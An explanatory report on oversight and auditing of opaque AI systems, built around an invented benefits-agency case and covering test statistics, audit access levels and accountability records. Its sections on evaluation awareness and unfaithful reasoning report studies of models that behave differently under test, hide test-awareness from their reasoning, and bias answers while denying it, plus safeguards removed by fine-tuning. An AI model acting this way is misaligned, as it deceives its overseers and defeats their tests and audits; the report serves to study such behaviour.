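# Real-time oversight of opaque AI systems and the loss of accountability records over time

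## What do opacity, oversight and accountability records mean?

Public authorities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan, or whose scan a doctor should look at first. Many of these systems are opaque. The people who must judge an opaque system cannot tell why it produced a given output by reading the code, the documentation or the weights (the numbers, often billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves). The people judging it need other evidence, which they can get by testing the system, watching it while it runs, and consulting records of what it did and what its makers and users intended.

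Assessors judge whether a system does what its maker claims. They include auditors, evaluators, regulators and investigators. Overseers watch a system while it runs and can stop or correct it.

### A benefits agency buys a system

An invented example makes these terms easier to follow. A public agency receives 2,000 claims for income support every working day, more than its staff can handle, and buys an AI system to help. The system reads each claim with its supporting documents and sorts it into one of three queues: pay, ask for more evidence, or refuse. When it recommends a refusal, it also writes a short paragraph of reasons. The model runs on the supplier's servers, and the agency's software sends it each claim over the network and gets back the queue and any reasons. The supplier can therefore change the model without the agency installing anything.

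On a typical day the system recommends 350 refusals. Five caseworkers share them, and one must confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. Payments and requests for evidence go out without an individual check. A shift supervisor watches the day's totals on a dashboard and can suspend the whole system.

| Party | Part in the case |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Builds the system, hosts the model and updates it. Regulators call this party the provider. |
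| Agency | Chooses the system, pays for it and uses it on claims. Regulators call this party the deployer. |
| Caseworkers | Confirm or reject each recommended refusal. |
| Shift supervisor | Watches the totals and can suspend the system. |
| Assessors | The agency's internal auditors, the data protection regulator, the national audit office, and the tribunal that hears appeals. |
| Claimants | Receive the money or go without it, and see only the letter. |

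### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the usual starting point on the subject, distinguishes three.

One form of opacity is secrecy, where people who know how a system works won't disclose it. A company keeps its algorithm secret to protect a commercial advantage, or to stop people from gaming the rules, as spammers would with a spam filter. In the benefits case, the supplier treats the weights as a trade secret, and its contract with the agency allows this.

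Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. Even if the supplier handed over everything, the agency might still not understand it, because reading code is a specialist skill and few benefits agencies employ people who can make sense of a machine-learning system.

The complexity of learned models is another source of opacity. Programmers don't write these models line by line. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples well, and nothing in that process favours steps that a person would recognise as reasons. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network (a layered web of simple calculations) that recognises handwritten digits. Anyone can print out all its weights, but the printout will contain no rule like one a person would give, such as "an eight has two loops".

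Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity call for different remedies. A court order or a confidential inspection can end secrecy, and training or hiring can supply expertise, but neither does much about complexity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated decision-making does not need AI and can also follow rules that people wrote in advance. A rule-based benefits system might be secret and baffling to a lay reader, yet an expert with full access could in principle trace any refusal to the rule that produced it. With a learned model, an expert with full access may still be unable to find a reason.

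### An actor, a forum and an account

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the everyday sense in which "accountable" is a compliment, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which someone can hold an actor to account. Records matter mainly to the mechanism. In an article on European governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Researchers on algorithms have since adopted this definition.

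Suppose a claimant appeals to a tribunal against an agency's refusal. The agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The agency must appear and must justify the refusal as well as report it. The tribunal can ask why the agency disregarded a payslip, find the explanation inadequate, and order the agency to pay. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences such as this order, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, but requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in getting a complainant redress.

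The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the agency publishes its refusal rates on a website, it is being transparent, and a forum may find the figures useful, but no one in particular is responsible for questioning them. If it consults claimants' groups before buying the system, it is inviting participation, but it has not yet done anything to account for. Orders from a minister are also excluded because they direct what the agency does without requiring it to explain itself.

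Real agencies face several forums at once. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and they want different things. A tribunal cares whether a refusal was lawful, an audit office may care what the system cost and whether it worked, and a claimants' association may care how the agency treats people. He calls this the problem of many eyes. Its counterpart, the problem of many hands, arises when a forum tries to find out who did what. The supplier's engineers, the officials who wrote the contract, the manager who decided how many caseworkers to assign, and the caseworker who clicked "confirm" might all have contributed to a wrongful refusal.

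### Why an account needs records

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Authorities now answer to citizens instead, but a forum still needs records to establish the facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who writes that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A tribunal can ask a human official why she refused a claim, and weigh her answer even if her memory is poor. When nobody can read a system's reasons, the tribunal depends much more on records made at the time.

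An accountability record is any record that lets an actor give its account and the forum check it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) divides these records into those from a system and those about it.

Records from a system show how it ran. The most familiar are logs, which the system or the software around it writes automatically. For one refused claim, the agency's log might hold the time, the documents given to the model, the model's version, its recommendation, and the name of the caseworker who confirmed it.

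Records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, tested, approved and monitored it. They include the contract, the risk assessment, the test results, the minutes of the meeting that approved the purchase, and the caseworkers' training manual. The core of this group is technical documentation, which sets out a system's purpose, design, data, tests, changes and known limits. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require some records of both kinds.

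A forum usually needs both the log and the documentation. A tribunal can learn from the log that, in a certain week, the system recommended refusing every claim that lacked a payslip. It needs the documentation to find out whether anyone intended this or had tested for it. The two records also depend on each other. For example, a log entry reading "version 4.2" is nearly useless to a reader who has no document describing that version.

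Automatic recording also has limits. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive measures, which capture events without human help, from active ones, which need a person to supply what the machine cannot capture. For example, software can record that a caseworker rejected a recommendation, but only the caseworker can explain why. Having many records also does not guarantee a usable account, since the information has to be relevant to the forum's question, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to its members.

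### Oversight and control

EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight can take place before a system goes into use, while it is operating, or afterwards, when people review its decisions. EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, for example before a letter refusing a claim is sent. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as ways to intervene. It also calls for a record of every override, so that the later account includes these interventions.

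*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight of a system as a layer around the task, and divides that layer by what the overseers look at. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, such as a caseworker rejecting the system's bad refusal of a claim. Systemic oversight deals with patterns, as when an analyst notices over a month that the system refuses too many self-employed claimants and asks the supplier to retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract. One person can hold several roles. The caseworker, for example, is both a user of the system and one of its overseers.

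People often use "control" as a synonym for oversight, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish the two in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as operational, acting before or during an event. An example is the agency's software blocking every refusal letter that lacks a caseworker's confirmation. Oversight either sits at the level of policy and governance or comes after the event, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones.

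This does not fully match EDPS or Gaube and colleagues, who treat live monitoring and intervention as the central case of oversight. The views are partly compatible, because Manheim and Homewood include "active oversight", in which people monitor a system in real time, and hold that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering a control. Real-time oversight can therefore keep its ordinary meaning of monitoring and intervening while the system operates, with control as the means of intervention. A supervisor who can see the dashboard but has no working suspend button can only monitor the system.

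### In the loop and on the loop

The caseworkers are humans in the loop. In this arrangement, the system makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal. The supervisor, who approves no individual payment, is a human on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people in this role as acting mainly as supervisors and intervening only when necessary.

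Definitions vary somewhat. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, described a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, and added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Its human on the loop can intervene during design and monitor operation. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, complains that many people who use the phrase never specify which loop they mean. The benefits agency could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop, meaning the loop that ends in a refusal, while 1,650 of its 2,000 daily claims pass through without anyone reviewing them individually.

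The person with the formal power to decide may not be the one who decides in practice. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, EDPS reports, frequently followed the tool. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". EDPS advises that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should oversee the system as if it were acting alone. It does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is in effect making the decisions.

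### Minutes and years

Each of the agency's five caseworkers receives 70 recommended refusals in a seven-hour working day. That leaves six minutes to read each claim, its documents and the system's paragraph of reasons, and to confirm or reject the recommendation. The supervisor may have an hour or two to notice a faulty update before the agency sends out many payments that it will later have to recover.

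People ask for an account much later. A claimant may appeal after some months. The audit office may examine the programme in its third year, and a parliamentary inquiry may open after the agency has replaced the system and the supplier has retired the model. Many of the people involved will have moved on by then. Bovens observes that officials often leave before it becomes obvious that the rules they introduced did not work very well. To find out what a caseworker had on her screen during those six minutes, the inquiry depends on what the agency and the supplier recorded that day and still hold.

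## Why can assessors not directly verify what an opaque system does?

Before the benefits agency signs its contract, its internal auditors want to know how often the system will get a claim wrong, for instance by refusing one that the agency should pay. With ordinary software, they could start from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, such as refuse a claim whenever the claimant's savings exceed a fixed limit. An auditor who reads code could find the line that compares savings with the limit and check it. Engineers can prove that a small enough program meets its specification for every possible input.

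A learned model has no line of code that states a given rule, and the supplier can only hope that training on past decisions produced an equivalent. So auditors have to run the system on some claims and infer from the results how it will treat the claims they haven't tried.

### What a clean test run can rule out

Suppose the auditors collect 10,000 past claims for which experienced caseworkers have established the correct outcome. They run them through the system and find no mistakes. The system may be faultless, or its error rate may be low enough that no mistakes appeared in 10,000 claims.

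If the system gets each claim wrong with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models.

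| Clean tests | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong outcomes not excluded, per million claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

An authority that decides a million claims a year could therefore pass the 10,000-claim test and still make 300 wrong decisions each year. The agency in the example handles about half a million, so it could make 150. It could also make none, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

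Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a system fails once in a hundred cases, 299 tests will expose the failure at least 95% of the time. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, 10,000 tests will still find no failures 36.8% of the time. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate.

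The conclusion of an audit also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, with the starting assumption serving as a legal presumption. Suppose the contract allows an error rate of at most 0.1%, and the auditors run 1,000 tests without finding an error, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. This result is not enough for the supplier if the agency presumes that the system is too error-prone until shown otherwise, but it gives the auditors no evidence against the system if the agency presumes that it complies.

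The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 similar items in each family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 10,000 tests carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong outcomes per million. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task are no substitute for independent tests either. It adds that a "0%" published without the number of tests doesn't establish that there were no wrong outcomes, because it may be a rounded figure.

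### When test claims differ from real ones

This arithmetic applies only to the population from which the test claims came, so the bound may be badly wrong if the real claims differ. Suppose the auditors take their 10,000 claims from an archive of scanned documents, while 2% of current claimants send phone photographs of their payslips. If the system gets one in ten of those claims wrong, it makes 2,000 mistakes per million claims, nearly seven times the supposed maximum. Testing more archived claims would lower the calculated bound without revealing any of these mistakes.

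Kaur measured such a gap for chatbots by comparing two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and under 0.06 with the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use; the test prompts imitate deliberate attacks and may resemble real attacks quite well.

Auditors can add photographed payslips to their sample once somebody thinks of them, but developers may not know in advance every way a system can fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) starts from this problem. The auditors could match their sample to current claims in every respect they know about and still miss a difference that causes the system to fail.

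### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test claims that closely match real ones may not be enough if the system can tell them apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term means only that something in the model's processing distinguishes a test from real use, and it does not imply consciousness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models were given 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their answers were scored by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. The models were asked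 directly, so the result doesn't show that they would draw the distinction unprompted or act on it.

A model's spontaneous remarks are a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only these remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined.

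Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to show when it takes a prompt to be a test. They used some 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they think they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's written reasoning. On a multiple-choice knowledge exam, the finished model printed the sign in 99.7% of answers, while its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17% of a sample. On a set of harmful requests, it printed the sign 2.6% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests while its reasoning rarely mentions them, but it can't show how often this happens in models not trained to do it.

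Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently in tests without being trained to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic's researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its signs of evaluation awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Tests can also overstate or understate misbehaviour. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a model may misbehave more than it would in real use if it treats a scenario as a harmless simulation, and less if it recognises a test of its conduct.

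*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. None of these studies involved a system that sorts benefit claims, and such a system may have little reason to behave differently when tested. The agency's auditors would still need evidence of this before assuming it.

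### Reasons that leave out the cause

If outputs are an incomplete guide, the auditors might turn to the system's own explanations. The benefits system writes a paragraph of reasons for every refusal, and many current models also produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. These explanations can be fluent and relevant without being faithful, which means reflecting what drove the output.

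Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested this with questions that nobody can easily check, such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. They first asked each model for its estimate and used the median answer as a threshold. Then they asked again, adding that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In another version, they swapped the two causes. The bet doesn't affect the number of spots, so an unbiased model's estimate should lead to the good donation about half the time.

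On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every estimate lands on the good side, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Gemini's reasoning often disclosed that it was adjusting the estimate, while much of the bias in the Claude models came with an explicit denial. In one case, where the good donation required a figure below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million. Along the way, its reasoning described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of the framing.

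The researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so they warn against using the scores to rank companies. They worked mainly from summaries of the commercial models' reasoning. When they examined the full text of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, however, they almost never found an acknowledgment of the bet's influence.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked AI coding tools to grade a file of written answers. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. The tools gave higher marks to answers attributed to a more capable model, and their reports mostly gave no hint that the names had affected the marks. Similarly, a claimant's postcode might influence a refusal while the written reasons mention only a missing payslip.

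Auditors can look for such an influence by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in the postcode. This shows a pattern across many claims, but not whether the postcode affected a particular one, which is what a tribunal needs to know when it hears a claimant's appeal. Similarly, Betley and colleagues could estimate what share of a model's answers the bet had biased, but not whether it had biased a particular answer.

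Researchers disagree about how much to conclude when a model's reasoning leaves out something that may have influenced its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the usual finding, in which a hint about the right answer changes a model's choices but its reasoning never mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention proves little because the hint may have had no influence. That objection is weaker against Betley and colleagues' results, in which many models denied the influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task, so a model that is faithful on one task may not be faithful on another. Automated monitors that read chains of thought have the same weakness.

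### Prompts, tools and updates

A test result applies to the system as it stood on the day of the test, and a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. One other influence is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before each input. Donnelly and colleagues varied one sentence of this prompt. When the model was told that it was under evaluation, the rate of section signs on the harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 93.9%. When it was told that it was not under evaluation, the rate fell to zero on those requests and from 99.7% to 0.1% on the knowledge exam.

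The sentence announcing an evaluation had far less effect when the model worked with tools. On one set of harmful tool-use tasks, the model printed the sign only 6.3% of the time even with that sentence. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the format, which differed greatly from their training examples. Betley and colleagues had a similar problem in their grading experiment, where an instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's coding tool but not in OpenAI's.

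Updates can also change behaviour. In the giraffe experiment, the open model Qwen3.6 was much less biased than Qwen3.5, so an auditor who relied on tests of the older version would have overestimated the newer one's bias. In the benefits case, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the 10,000 clean tests would then apply to a system the agency no longer uses.

Repeating the tests only partly solves the problem. At six minutes a claim, establishing the correct outcome for 10,000 claims takes 1,000 hours, or about 29 working days for all five caseworkers. Afterwards, a computer can rerun the set with little effort and compare the queues. But the stored claims gradually stop resembling current ones, and the supplier may start adjusting the model to pass the tests.

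Direct verification becomes harder as systems do more. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that reliability also covers retrieval, memory, tools and permissions, which average benchmark accuracy does not measure. If the agency let its system write to employers and act on the replies, the auditors would have to test sequences of actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that nobody can list all the sequences such a system might produce, because people use it for its flexibility.

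### How far interpretability helps

Interpretability research tries to understand a model from its internal workings, mainly its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. If this research succeeded completely, assessors could directly examine the cause of a refusal. So far it can recover some useful information.

Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with linear probes, simple calculations that sort activations into categories. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of the 3,000 responses they checked from each model contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the text. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified made some models mention tests more often.

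It is harder to tell whether such methods can give a reliable answer about one particular response, because researchers usually have no correct answer to check against. Donnelly and colleagues had one, because they could see whether the section sign appeared. They tested how well three kinds of method predicted the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, reached 0.72. An Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance.

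Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues, though they tested only one model. An assessor could use methods of this quality to choose which responses to examine more closely, but not to certify that a model had treated a test like real use. Certifying the benefits system would require much more, because the assessor would have to explain what drives its refusals in a way that also holds for untested claims. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which the agency's supplier keeps secret.

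### Medicines, pilots and human officials

It may seem unfair to hold AI to this standard, because people often trust a record of performance without knowing what produces it. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and passengers board aircraft without being able to inspect the pilot's thinking. Before the agency bought its system, it relied on officials whose reasoning was just as hidden. Perhaps people should extend the same trust to a model that performs well.

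Kaur's comparison with medicine shows that trust doesn't require full inspection. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, regulators began to require trials large enough to support the claims made for a drug. The rule of three applies to patients in the same way as to benefit claims. Cen and Alur make a similar comparison with cars, whose safety and fuel economy American regulators check by audit. They consider the ability to query a system and observe its outputs the minimum that an AI auditor needs, but add that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

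But a tablet cannot detect that it is part of a trial, and its manufacturer can't change the active ingredient and keep the approval. The benefits agency could reduce the second difference with a contract that forbids changing the model without new tests, but it has no equally simple way to prevent the model from detecting a test.

Evaluation awareness isn't unique to AI, since pilots know when an examiner is in the cockpit. But pilots have their own lives at stake on every ordinary flight, and an examiner who watches a pilot handle a few emergencies can draw on long experience of how human skill carries over from one situation to another. It is less safe to infer from a few tests how a language model will behave in other situations. Kaur notes that a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

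Human officials are the closest comparison. They too may give reasons that leave out what influenced their decisions, but a tribunal can question an official about the case, compare her decisions with those of her colleagues, and expect her to worry about her job. Her mistakes also affect fewer claims. A caseworker who misreads a new kind of payslip affects at most the 70 claims she receives that day, and a colleague may read it correctly. If the system misreads it, the same mistake can recur in every claim with that kind of payslip.

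## What can each kind of audit establish?

How much the benefits agency's auditors can find out depends largely on the access that the supplier and the agency give them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts this access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations, and its gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

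Outside-the-box access gives an auditor material related to the model, such as documentation, code, training data and internal test results, and sometimes help from the developer's staff. An auditor can have this access with or without access to the model itself.

| Access | What the auditor does | What a finding can support | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Runs test claims, compares paired claims, tries to provoke failures | The system fails on these inputs, or rarely fails on inputs like them | Very rare failures, causes, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
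| Grey-box | Also reads probabilities or some activations | An attribute pushes the model towards refusal, even where the outcome stays the same | Anything that depends on internals the supplier withholds |
| White-box | Searches for failures with gradients, examines activations, fine-tunes a copy | The model has failures that ordinary tests missed, holds certain information, or keeps abilities that training had suppressed | A full explanation of most decisions, and how the agency uses them |
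| Outside-the-box | Reads documents, code and data, and questions staff | People did or didn't test, approve and correct the system properly | Whether the running system matches its documents |

### Three audits of the benefits system

Suppose the auditors have only black-box access and want to know whether a claimant's postcode affects refusals. They take 1,000 claims from a prosperous district and copy each one, changing only the postcode to one from a poor district. In 940 pairs, the system makes the same decision on both versions. In the other 60, it refuses only the version with the poor postcode 45 times and only the version with the prosperous postcode 15 times.

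Some of these differences may be noise, since a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs. But noise alone should split them about evenly between the two postcodes, like tosses of a coin, and 60 tosses produce a split of 45 to 15 or more uneven less than once in 5,000 tries. The auditors can conclude that the postcode affects the decision and that the poor one adds about 30 refusals per 1,000 claims of this kind.

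If the pairs had shown no difference, the result would have ruled out only the postcode as a cause of refusals. People in the poor district may be more likely to photograph their payslips, and a system that misreads photographs would refuse them more often even if it ignored postcodes. Grey-box access would make the test more sensitive. If the supplier's interface also returned probabilities, the auditors could see that a postcode raised the chance of refusal from 30% to 40% in a claim that the system would pay either way.

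Inspecting the model itself might provide evidence that something has no influence, which is hard to show by testing. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers that look even-handed. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence, because the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander. The agency's auditors could look for claimants' nationality in the same way. Failing to find it wouldn't prove that nationality has no influence, since a better classifier might detect it. Even then, the auditors would know only that the information is present, not whether it affects refusals.

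Fine-tuning can test whether a correction has removed a behavior or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards. If the supplier says that it has trained away a bias against one nationality, the auditors could train a copy of the model on a few new claims and see whether the bias returns. Auditors without white-box access can sometimes use methods developed by people who had it on another model. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

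The auditors can review the agency's approvals without running the model, by reading the minutes and test reports and asking officials what they knew. They might find that the supplier tested version 4.1, that the agency went live with version 4.2, and that nobody who signed the approval asked about the difference. They could not learn this by running test claims through the model, and the finding holds even if version 4.2 works well. An agency with faultless approval records may still be running a system that misreads payslips.

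Documents also help auditors decide what to test. If the supplier's internal report mentions trouble with handwriting, the auditors can start there. Training data can also contain unexpected problems. Casper and colleagues cite reviews of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets auditors query a system and see its outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can't study a component, such as an output filter, separately from the rest. They also get unreliable explanations of the system's behavior and little help in fixing the problems they find.

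Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She calls all five limitations in the paper wrong, but she accepts most of the facts behind them and disputes their importance. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, such as black patients getting worse treatment, and that the people who will fix the problem should find its cause. An auditor who also did the repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. She considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would rather test for meaningful harm.

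She also rejects the charge that black-box auditors depend on guesswork, because she uses all the historical data she can get about how a system treated people. Such data are useful because past claimants come from the population that matters, and the model had no test to detect when it decided their claims. If the agency refuses disabled claimants twice as often as others in similar circumstances, a regulator can act on that without knowing which weights are responsible.

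However, the records O'Neil uses don't count as black-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition, which covers only sending queries to a system. O'Neil gets them from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. The two sides therefore disagree partly about terminology, since both want more than query access.

The agency also has no historical data of its own before it signs the contract, because the data exist only once a system has begun deciding about people. The records show whom the system refused, but they show which refusals were wrong only if somebody has re-examined the claims. A commenter on O'Neil's post worried about confounding factors, such as differences in circumstances that may give two groups different refusal rates.

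O'Neil accepts flawed reasoning inside a system as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. That standard is sensible for common harms to groups the auditor has thought of. Casper and colleagues are right that it protects less well against failures that haven't occurred yet, because a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions. They are also right that anyone who must establish the cause needs more access. For example, a tribunal deciding whether nationality led to a particular refusal has to determine the cause itself rather than leave it to the people who repair the system.

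Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They treat black-box access as the minimum, and point out that an auditor can run the same black-box test on different suppliers' systems and repeat it after a supplier retrains its model. They think auditors will often need some additional information, but rarely the entire learning pipeline.

Suppliers often resist wider access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could use an interface that runs white-box methods on the supplier's servers without letting anyone copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. These measures would address suppliers' concerns about trade secrets, but they would not overcome a wish to avoid embarrassing findings.

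### The organisation, the model and the application

Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit examines who in an organisation may approve a system, who is responsible for its risks, and whether staff follow the procedures. A model audit examines the trained model, often before anyone has adapted it to a particular job. An application audit examines the complete arrangement in use, which in the benefits case includes the photographed payslips, the rules for the three queues, and five caseworkers with six minutes for each refusal.

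Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, make similar distinctions for people who check compliance with that law. They separate controls, which concern how an organisation works, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Each check targets one or more of the data, the model, the processes and the final product. For example, checking that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy is a test of the model, while confirming that a person can take over from the system is a control on processes and the final product.

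An accurate model may still be used in an application that produces bad results. Suppose the supplier sells the same model to ten agencies and an auditor finds that it reads documents accurately. Nine agencies send doubtful claims to the queue for more evidence, and the tenth sends them to the refusal queue. The model audit is correct for all ten, but claimants at the tenth agency will receive many more wrongful refusals. A governance audit might reveal who chose that setting and whether anyone objected, but it wouldn't count the wrongful refusals.

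### When a finding lapses

The results of the paired test and the inspection of activations apply only to the system and the claims that the auditors examined. They may no longer hold when the supplier changes the model or the system prompt, or when different people start making claims, for example after a large factory closes and thousands of shift workers apply with irregular payslips.

The finding that nobody asked questions about version 4.2 remains valid, because it concerns what officials did at the time. But it doesn't show how they approved version 4.3.

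Auditors need to state the version, the prompt, the source of the claims and the date with each result. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. That leaves open which changes are substantial, and a supplier that updates its model every two weeks has a reason to call most updates minor.

Continuous auditing shortens the time an agency relies on an outdated result. The agency could rerun its stored test claims before each new version goes live and refuse the update if the results get worse. It could also monitor outcomes and incoming data every day. The tests Buscemi and colleagues recommend include drift detection, which looks for changes in the data a system receives.

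Daily monitoring can reveal large changes sooner than small ones. Suppose 200 claims a day come from self-employed people, and the system normally refuses 17.5% of them. The daily refusal rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If an update raises the rate to 25%, an alarm set at 2.8 standard deviations has about an even chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rises only to 19%, the agency needs to pool about 25 working days of claims for the same chance of detecting the change.

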